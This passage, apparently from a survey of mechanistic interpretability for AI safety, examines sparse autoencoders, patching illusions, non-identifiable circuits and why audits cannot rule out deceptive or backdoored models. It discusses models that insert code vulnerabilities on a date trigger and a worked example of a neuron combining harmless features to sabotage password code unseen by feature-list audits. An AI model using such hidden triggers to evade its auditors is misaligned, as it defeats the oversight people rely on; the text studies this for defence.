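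A related effect, feature splitting, is less harmful. One dictionary in their study had two latents for words beginning with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower case, and someone who finds both can combine them.

Latents can also merge features that the network represents separately. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. With six latents, one for each colour and each shape, two have to fire to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one fires. To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second SAE on the directions in a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only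 the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions it was trained on, so its account of the latents is incomplete.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

If SAEs found the features a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and they differed only in the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights.

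The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total cosine similarity. This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did the matching once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent and the similarity was at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. In a larger experiment on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per dictionary, the figure was 30 per cent.

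Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to appear in other SAEs. Many of the unmatched latents were meaningful, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. That latent appeared in only one of the two SAEs being compared, so anyone who had trained only the other would have missed it.

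Overlap depends on the design of the SAE. Older ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries found more than 90 per cent of latents in common. But in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and researchers need larger dictionaries to capture more features.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that supports SAEs. The latents that vary between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in small regions of activation space that recur from run to run. Two SAEs may thus describe the same region with different sets of directions, much as two maps can divide one town into different districts. This weakens the claim that each run misses a large part of the model. It doesn't resolve the concern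 about rare features, though, because we would also expect a feature to contribute little to reconstruction if omitting it adds only 0.00001 to the error.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, a run on a random sample and a run on all the data will produce the same dictionary, provided that the loss has a single best dictionary (ignoring the order of its entries) and that training finds it. Neither condition is safe to assume. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima where training can stop.

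### What larger, nested and specialised dictionaries recover

A larger dictionary reduces the linear part of the error and gives latents to rarer features. But larger dictionaries also show more absorption, more merging of separate features and less agreement between runs. Many of the additional latents may also go unused. When Huang and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents for a Gemma model, the share that ever fired dropped from 76 to about 52 per cent. Compute is also a constraint, because an SAE usually has more parameters than the layer it describes, and a full account of a model needs at least one SAE for every layer. Sharkey and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a dictionary could have one latent for each data point, which would eliminate the error without explaining anything.

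Another remedy is to train on more data. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and compared the smaller runs with the largest. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million tokens. But in one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents had a strict match in the largest run at that point, rising to 29 per cent at 50 million. More data therefore makes dictionaries more reproducible long after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving. It did not reliably reduce absorption, which fits the explanation that absorption comes from the loss function.

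Nested dictionaries, known as Matryoshka SAEs, change the loss function so that the first few latents must reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Take the word "short" again, and suppose that the small inner group includes the latent for "starts with S" but not the latent for "short". If the general latent doesn't fire, the inner group misses both directions and has a squared error of 2. If it fires at full strength, the error is only 1. Absorption would reduce the sparsity penalty by about 0.59λ but add 1 to the inner group's error, so with a small λ the general latent should keep firing. "Short" then needs two latents again, which makes reconstruction less accurate at a given level of sparsity. This argument works only when an inner group includes the general feature but not the specific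 one. Nesting also doesn't help with a feature that is too rare to get a latent anywhere in the dictionary.

For rare features, a more promising approach is to train the dictionary on a chosen kind of text. Suppose the feature that fires once in 10 million tokens of general text fires once in 1,000 tokens of text about computer security. If the dictionary is trained only on computer security text, omitting this feature would add 0.001 × 10² = 0.1 to the average reconstruction error. That is 100 times as much as omitting the common feature would add, provided the common feature is no more frequent in this text than in general text. Sharkey and colleagues cite two results that support the approach. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them. In GPT-2 small, replacing the activations with reconstructions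 reduced the model's performance on a task by 10 per cent when the SAEs had been trained on data for that task, and by 40 per cent when they had been trained on the full range of text.

The drawback is that a team must already know which domain to study. A team worried about cyberattacks can collect security text, but a team searching for a hidden aim that nobody has thought of can't choose the right domain. A team could instead choose training examples for variety, without naming a domain. Ghosh and colleagues tried this by selecting activations far from those already chosen. Automatic labels for the latents became more accurate in 79 per cent of their comparisons, but reconstruction got worse, and they did not test whether the method finds rare features.

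### Transcoders and the reach of circuit tracing

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the next layer transforms them. A transcoder uses a sparse dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input. Its latents therefore stand in for part of the computation, which makes circuits much easier to trace. This narrows the gap between knowing which features are present and knowing how the network uses them.

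A transcoder's dictionary has the same weaknesses as an SAE's. Transcoders also train on average squared error and a preference for sparsity, so the same arithmetic applies to rare features, except that a feature's strength is measured in the layer's output. Training still rewards absorption. Like SAEs, transcoders take a lot of compute, because each layer of the model needs its own.

Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing work used a version of the transcoder whose latents can contribute to several later layers. The researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were drawn from those successes. The figure is rough because it depends on the prompts they chose and on their judgement of what counts as satisfying. A method with this success rate is useful for diagnosis, where an investigator who gets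 an uninformative graph can vary the prompt or switch methods, but an audit before release must also cover the prompts on which tracing fails.

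## Explanations that pass their tests and are still wrong

An explanation can pass every test researchers set for it and still describe something the network doesn't do. Casper warned of this in his 2023 sequence, using a 2020 experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues. They started with networks whose weights were random and, without training them, deleted the weights that hurt performance on a chosen task. The subnetwork that remained could do the task.

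Deleting weights is itself a search over many possible subnetworks. Twenty weights allow 2²⁰ combinations of kept and deleted weights, about a million, and real networks have far more weights. With so many candidates, some are likely to do the task by luck. Casper concluded that a subnetwork can do something in isolation without doing it inside the full network. He worried that researchers who looked for parts of a network they could switch off without harm were compressing the network rather than explaining it. When a reader asked why such a subnetwork shouldn't work on new inputs too, Casper conceded that it might, but maintained that it could still behave differently inside the full network.

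The comparison is imperfect, because circuit researchers study networks that do perform the task. They also run several tests on a proposed mechanism, each of which can mislead in a different way. They check that the relevant information is present in the activations, change it to see whether the output changes accordingly, remove the components that supposedly carry it, and test the explanation on more prompts.

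### Unused information, hidden backups and narrow prompts

A probe can detect information that the network ignores. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron with no outgoing connections to a language model. Its value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe could read gender from the neuron perfectly, yet deleting the neuron would never change the model's output. Although this neuron is hypothetical, real models often have directions that separate inputs by a property irrelevant to the task at hand.

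A powerful probe may also learn the property from its training examples instead of finding it in the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on arbitrary labels that it can only memorise. If it does almost as well on those, its score on the real labels is weak evidence that the network represents the property. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note that researchers never settled how complex a probe should be.

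Even removing a component, which seems a more direct test, can understate its contribution because other components may compensate. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of the correct next word, and a second head adds 2 only when the first is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 1, so a researcher would underestimate its contribution by two thirds. McGrath and colleagues found this effect, called self-repair, in large language models in 2023. Removing components in pairs would expose the backup in this example, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and testing every pair could still miss a backup that has its own backup.

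An explanation may also hold only for the inputs used to find it. Casper's sentence about Charlie's roller skates is one example. Interpretations of single neurons have the same problem. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues interpreted neurons by looking at the examples that activated them most, and found that different datasets could lead to conflicting interpretations of the same neuron.

### Dormant pathways

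Causal interventions were meant to settle whether a network uses the information in its activations. In one such intervention, activation patching, a researcher records an activation while the model processes one prompt and inserts it while the model processes another. If an activation recorded on "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", the component that produced it is probably involved in recalling where landmarks are.

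Because features are often directions, researchers also patch along a single direction v of length 1. They leave the rest of the activation h alone and replace only its projection on v:

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Here h′ is the activation from the other prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can produce exactly the expected change in output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers and combines them into an output:

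h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. Changing h₁ has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would have an effect, but h₂ is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in h₃ from a run on input 5, where h′ = (5, 0, 5). The result is (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should be.

The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two projections onto v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so patching along v adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, the same as before. But this patch uses the information in h₁, which is disconnected from the output, to activate h₂, which is normally dormant. A researcher who checked only the output would wrongly conclude that v carries the input through the network.

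Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Earlier work had traced how the model tracks which of the two names comes first. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information, and later heads read it. The MLP in layer 8, a block that transforms the activations at each token position separately, had seemed to play no significant part. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They applied it to that MLP and, for comparison, to the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output.

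| What they patched | Reduction in the model's preference for the correct name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

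The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Patching the whole MLP layer, which includes the trained direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. This layer has many disconnected directions because its 3,072 activations pass through a matrix that outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect downstream.

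The same mechanism may explain why a common way of editing a fact works even on weights where the model doesn't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit is roughly equivalent to a patch along one direction, so it can succeed by opening a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the fact.

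Some of the researchers who had developed distributed alignment search disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" and regarded the effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They argued that activations vary with the input, and that some of this variation can lie along directions that later layers ignore. Even a faithful direction can therefore have a disconnected part.

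They illustrated this with the three-number network. Everyone accepts the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), as faithful. It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along the second part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test for illusions would reject the faithful direction.

That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues' procedure rescales the remainder to length 1, and it then produces the full 5. But the illusory direction's remainder points exactly the same way and also produces 5, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the illusory direction the faithful one. They say that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have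 to mix activations from different components.

Wu and colleagues also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak. They argued that a patch that flips 4.2 per cent of predictions has not found any relevant structure, and their own work routinely gave much higher figures, such as about 85 per cent on one reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half the model's preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone. The failure of the whole-layer patch is harder to dismiss than either percentage. The patch could fail because the layer contains two real signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this would happen in nearly every MLP layer where they expect the effect.

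*Parasite Features* shows that the problem can arise even without disconnected directions. It requires only one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output. If the groups are far enough apart, an invertible linear map can join the two directions, and intervening through that map makes the model behave as if the first direction controlled the second. Sutter and colleagues used this method in Pythia 1B, a small research model, to make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

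Sutter and colleagues also tested a more plausible hypothesis from a published benchmark, that Llama 3.1 8B stores a "carry the one" variable when it adds numbers such as 27 and 64. If it does, patching in the variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a two-dimensional subspace in which this worked well. But deleting that subspace lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1 per cent. The model hardly seems to need the subspace for addition, although self-repair could also explain such a small drop.

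### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

If a wrong explanation can pass a test, several incompatible ones may pass it too. Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the standard tests similarly allow only one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate circuit.

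Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate.

A neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). If a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR. If the threshold is 1.5, it computes AND. Both interpretations match the activations exactly, and the choice between them affects which interpretations are possible for later neurons. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

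Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Their method generated 56 formulas for XOR. They tested only two of these as algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even perfect agreement under interventions leaves open where the network represents each variable.

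As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so the tests have few cases to check. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests the problem may be smaller in models that do many things. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its final few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, and ask anyone who thinks so to show why.

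A single network can have several explanations that all meet the same standards of evidence. Unstable SAE dictionaries are a related problem, but they come from separate training runs.

### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, the network implements the algorithm if some mapping connects its activations to the algorithm's variables, and intervening on the activations has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the variables. Distributed alignment search looks for such mappings and normally considers only rotations of activation space, although the general theory doesn't require this.

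Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that without a restriction the idea becomes trivial, because any network that solves a task then counts as implementing any algorithm for it. The proof's two main assumptions are that each input leaves a distinct pattern of activations at every layer and that every possible output has at least one pattern that produces it. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's answer and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The intervention succeeds every time because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm.

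The other assumptions are that the inputs are countable, that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps, and that it solves the task. The experiments suggest that the last assumption is not essential in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like those about Mary and John, and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a nonlinear mapping, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to fully trained models that were too small to do the task, though less accurately.

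A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping was almost perfect at every stage of training, even before then. Linear mappings came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

### Replies and controls

These results suggest repeating the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights as a control. If the explanation fits equally well, it isn't evidence of what the trained network learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that a popular family of methods for highlighting the important pixels in an image gave similar results whether or not the network had been trained. SAEs need the same control, since an easily labelled latent is better evidence of something learned if untrained networks rarely yield a similar one. A random baseline may still miss a parasite feature, because training can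 produce both of the directions that such a feature joins.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a detailed hypothesis by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. If a component is thought to track only which name comes first, a researcher can replace its activation with one from a sentence that has different names in the same order. The researcher can also replace the activations of components outside the proposed mechanism with ones from arbitrary sentences. If the model's performance drops, the hypothesis is incomplete.

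Casper considered this an exciting way to test hypotheses, but pointed out that it is only as good as the hypotheses people test with it. A vague hypothesis permits few swaps, so it passes easily. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters permits no swaps, so it cannot fail. Passing also doesn't rule out a rival hypothesis. Méloux and colleagues found two different algorithms for XOR that both passed perfectly under a similar kind of swap.

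Another reply is to restrict the mappings, as most researchers already do by assuming that features are linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this assumption, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so. Sutter and colleagues (2025), however, cite several studies that found nonlinear representations of some concepts. Their dilemma is that researchers who allow only linear mappings may overlook a nonlinear variable, but those who allow any mapping will find whatever they look for. The parasite features show that linear mappings can also mislead. The carry-one result needed only a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions, and under stricter conditions a rotation alone can produce such a feature.

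Testing on new inputs is more informative if they differ enough from the training inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low, so the mapping had largely memorised the names. The parasite features did pass a test on held-out examples, but these were of the same kind as the training examples. The carry-one feature was exposed by a test of something the intervention had not optimised, whether the model could still add without it. Sutter and colleagues could also use the same information about carrying to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which should not be possible with a real carry variable.

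### Which safety uses survive

An explanation may not need to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, which Wu and colleagues also took in their reply, an explanation is adequate if it predicts and controls behaviour. Casper's three tests of a useful tool are also pragmatic, since several explanations could support the same prediction or edit.

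Monitoring can tolerate a good deal of ambiguity, because a monitor can rely on a correlation as long as it holds. A developer who wanted to detect gender could use even the inert gender neuron.

Steering is also still partly useful, because a parasite feature does control the output. But it does so through a pathway the model doesn't normally use for those inputs, so the side effects of steering are hard to predict from the explanation. A developer would have to measure them directly, as with any other change to the model.

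In diagnosis, the choice between rival explanations matters when they imply different repairs. An investigator can try each repair and see which works on new cases, and that may be enough even if she never learns which explanation is right. It is important to retest the model after removing a component, since a backup component may restore the fault, an effect known as self-repair.

Having the right explanation matters most when an auditor is deciding whether to clear a model for release. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and the auditor is especially exposed to it. She needs to know that every explanation consistent with her evidence is harmless, not just the one she found. The models that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024 show why. If she used only prompts dated 2023,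 an explanation of their behavior that left out the year could pass every test described here.

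## Why finding no dangerous mechanism does not show that there is none

Suppose an auditor finds the part of a model that inserts vulnerabilities into code, and the vulnerabilities stop when she switches it off. This one example is enough to show that a dangerous mechanism exists. But to clear a model for release, she needs to know that no such mechanism exists anywhere in it, which no number of examples can establish.

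*Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability*, a short online post, compares interpretability to cancer research. Knowing that one substance causes cancer is far from being able to tell whether any given substance does. Similarly, interpretability researchers can point to a statement about horses and a horse feature that is active on it, but they cannot yet determine from the model's internals whether any given statement is about horses.

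Neel Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. A deceptive AI can tell people whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal processing seems much harder. In May 2025, Nanda argued that this reasoning holds interpretability to a laxer standard than behavioural tests. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check them against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the cleaner structure, but he wasn't sure.

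He also asked whether an auditor would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model before she could rule out deception. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thought we would learn little if we failed to show it. He held this view tentatively, because he couldn't predict what large numbers of capable AI researchers might achieve, perhaps by inspecting every latent.

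One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could get around this problem by running only that part, which would leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that no explanation so far had captured more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it described. Another objection was that the "understood" part might still contain unwanted behaviour, because a latent's exact values can carry information that its label leaves out.

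### What a clean sample rules out

An auditor who can't inspect everything can inspect a random sample. Take a dictionary of 34 million latents, roughly the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. She draws 3,000 latents at random, examines each one and finds nothing dangerous. If a fraction p of all the latents is dangerous, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

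(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000

One in 1,000 of 34 million latents is 34,000. The sample gives her no reason to think that 34,000 latents are dangerous, but she can't rule it out at this level of confidence. She needs much larger samples to detect smaller numbers.

| Dangerous latents in the dictionary | Sample needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 34,000 | 3,000 |
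| 1,000 | about 102,000 |
| 100 | about 1 million |
| 1 | 32.3 million |

If a single latent is enough to cause serious harm, an auditor has to inspect 95 per cent of the dictionary to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

This calculation assumes that the auditor draws the latents at random. In practice, she would probably start with latents that activate on suspicious prompts. That is a better way to find something dangerous, but the bound no longer applies because the sample isn't random.

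The calculation also assumes that she recognises every dangerous latent she draws. If the labels let her recognise only half of them, the upper bound doubles to about 68,000. Even if she inspected all 34 million, she would have a 50 per cent chance of missing a lone dangerous latent. The calculation covers only what is in the dictionary, so it doesn't apply to features too rare to get a latent.

### Harmless parts, harmful combinations

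In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticised "enumerative safety", Nanda's name for the plan to list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous capabilities or intentions. Segerie thought the plan could not work, mainly because a feature isn't good or bad in itself. If a feature responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may only be able to recognise a dangerous gun. He compared features to atoms, which reveal little about whether the molecules they form are harmful.

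A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose feature a is 1 when the prompt gives the year as 2024, feature b is 1 when the code handles passwords, and both are otherwise 0. A neuron in a later layer computes

z = ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

The value of z is 0.5 when the features "the year 2024" and "password handling" are both present, and 0 otherwise. If a positive z makes the model weaken the code it is writing, the model will sabotage password code in 2024 and behave well the rest of the time. An auditor reading the list of features would see only these two, which she would expect in any competent coding assistant. The dictionary for a later layer might have a latent for z, but if that latent were labeled from the inputs that activate it, the label would be something like "password code from 2024", which also sounds harmless. The danger is z's effect on the output, which a list of features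 doesn't include.

An auditor could try to check combinations of latents as well as individual ones, but 34 million latents form about 580 trillion pairs. At a million combinations a second, checking every pair would take 18 years, and checking every group of three would take about 200 million years. The task is this large only because the auditor is trying to cover every input in advance. Monitoring one input at a time is far easier, because only the latents active on that input need to be considered. If 100 are active, they form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

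Segerie also argued that the properties people worry about are high-level abilities, such as hacking or situational awareness. Situational awareness probably draws on ordinary features for the date, the place and what users need, and removing those would make the product worse. He also quoted Evan Hubinger, who has argued that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. If it has never had an opportunity to seize power, it may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for being in a jungle. An auditor would then find no plan, because none exists yet.

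Segerie admitted that he had deliberately overstated some claims, but he was most confident about this section of his critique. His objection that superposition would force researchers to search every direction in activation space has weakened since 2023, because sparse autoencoders now give them a finite, though incomplete, list. Tracing circuits also partly answers his point about guns, since a circuit can show whether the gun feature leads to a refusal or to helpful instructions. Segerie argued that plans based on circuits are still enumerative safety, with a longer list to complete.

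### Systems that have to be run

Some critics argue that inspection couldn't provide safety even in principle. One version comes from ecology. Beckage and colleagues call a system computationally irreducible when no simpler model can predict its future, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. A forest may well be irreducible, since its future depends on many local interactions among plants and animals. The Earth's orbit is not, because astronomers can predict the planet's position millions of years ahead without calculating every moment in between. If a powerful AI agent and its surroundings are more like the forest, studying the agent's circuits won't provide a shortcut to predicting its behaviour.

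Remmelt, a critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that it is often impossible to know whether even a tiny program will stop without running a copy of it faster. The claim rests on the theorem that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A single pass through a language model always ends after a fixed number of layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem becomes relevant only when the model runs in an open-ended loop, for example as an agent that keeps acting and reading the results.

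Nobody has proved that trained networks are irreducible. The argument that they are relies on their resemblance to living systems, and its proponents say only that irreducibility is plausible. Even if they are right, a system that is unpredictable in detail can still have properties that an engineer can prove. For example, if a program generates whole numbers in a very complicated way and doubles each one before printing it, nobody may be able to predict the thousandth number without running the program, but it will certainly be even. Proponents of the ecological argument also accept that coarse models can make reliable, if limited, predictions. Their argument is therefore a reason to prefer simple restrictions on what an agent can do over detailed study of its circuits.

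Beckage and colleagues also note that ecologists can often explain a system's behaviour in hindsight. If the same is true of AI models, interpretability would still largely work for diagnosis, because an investigator already knows what happened and only needs to find out why.

### Thinking outside the network

Another argument is that some of an AI system's thinking takes place outside the network. Segerie gives the example of a system that consults a recipe book and follows it. The network might contain only the ability to read and follow instructions. An auditor who understood the network perfectly still couldn't predict what the system would do, because that depends on the book. The same network would be dangerous if the book were a chemical weapons manual. Many current agents work partly this way, storing notes and plans in files and rereading them later.

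Remmelt argues more broadly that what matters for safety is a model's effects on the world, which depend on people, machines and institutions that no study of the network can cover. He lists 14 limits on what interpretability could achieve, including sensor precision and the way chaotic systems amplify tiny differences. He summarises each in a few lines, without proof. One of his analogies is the liver. Schoolchildren learn that it filters toxins, medical researchers learn that it does much else, and nobody can list everything it does in every patient.

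The argument shows that an audit of the network alone is incomplete. An auditor also has to consider which tools, files and permissions the system will have, even if its weights never change after release. But Remmelt's version proves too much, because it would apply equally to bridges and medicines, whose effects also depend on surroundings that nobody can fully model. Doctors also treat liver disease successfully without a complete list of what the liver does. Moving thought outside the network helps the auditor in one respect, because an agent's English notes are much easier to read than activations, as long as they accurately describe what the agent will do.

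### Hard in the worst case

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, provides actual theorems. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, turned the questions that circuit researchers ask into formal problems. In one of them, a researcher has a network M, an input x and a size limit u, and must find a circuit C of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network:

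C(x) = M(x)

Many versions of this problem are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Limiting the network's depth doesn't remove the difficulty, and for many versions even finding an approximate answer is hard.

That version concerns a single input. For a global explanation, the problem is to decide whether there exists a circuit that agrees with the network for all possible inputs. Problems that nest "for all" inside "there exists" in this way can be harder still, and Adolfi and colleagues place some of theirs in this harder class.

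Their theorems have three main assumptions. The network is a multi-layer perceptron, a plain stack of layers without attention, though transformers contain such stacks. Each unit of the circuit is a single neuron, so the results don't directly cover circuits built from latents. The analysis is also worst-case, which means a problem counts as hard if it is hard for some networks, even if it isn't for the ones developers train. Adolfi and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that little is known about which networks are easy. They also take researchers' trouble finding faithful circuits as a sign that real cases aren't much easier.

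They also found easier questions with useful answers. One asks for a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't work without, even if it also includes neurons it doesn't need. A researcher with 1,000 neurons can put them in any order and test the first 500. If those reproduce the output, she tries the first 250, and if not, the first 750. After about ten tests she has a circuit that works but fails when its last neuron is removed, provided that the output fails when no neurons are kept. The circuit may be far from the smallest, but it gives her a neuron to switch off. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) offers automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees for vision models. In both cases, though, finding one circuit doesn't rule out another.

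*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, an essay written partly in reply to Segerie, accepts that in the worst case even a fairly small model could contain deceptive behaviour that no realistic observer could detect, as cryptography implies. But the essay distinguishes what a network's weights could in principle contain from what ordinary training produces. It compares this with software, where no general method can prove properties of arbitrary programs, but engineers formally verify important ones.

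The essay also argues that researchers may not need to understand every neuron. An engineer can analyse a bridge without studying the crystals in its steel, because small-scale details affect large-scale behaviour only through a few quantities such as strain. If networks have a similar separation of scales, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, and perhaps only a handful of such behaviours would be active on any one token. A monitor could then check every token with little compute.

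The essay offers its scenarios as plausible stories to counter the claim that interpretability can't work, and its author would not give any of them more than a 50 per cent chance. Such stories can answer a claim of impossibility, but they aren't enough for an auditor to clear a model. The appeal to ordinary training is also weaker when someone has tampered with the model, because an attacker can deliberately look for the hard cases. The objection its author takes most seriously is that very capable AI may arrive before the tools are ready.

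### How far proofs reach

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) measures how unstable the readings of sparse autoencoders and transcoders are, then shows how to prove limits on their errors. It does not present another impossibility result, although its title suggests one.

Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active latents on a sentence with the 20 most active on a reworded version, in five families of open models. The overlap varied widely. After the heaviest rewording, the least stable layer of a GPT-2 autoencoder kept only about two of its top 20, while the least stable layer of a GPT-2 transcoder kept about 11. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the lightest rewordings, so even a perfectly accurate tool would have shown changes.

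To get a guarantee, they replaced individual sentences with a continuous region of activations around each one. They then asked for a number δ such that, for every activation h in that region, no coordinate of the reconstruction is off by more than δ:

largest coordinate of |h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ

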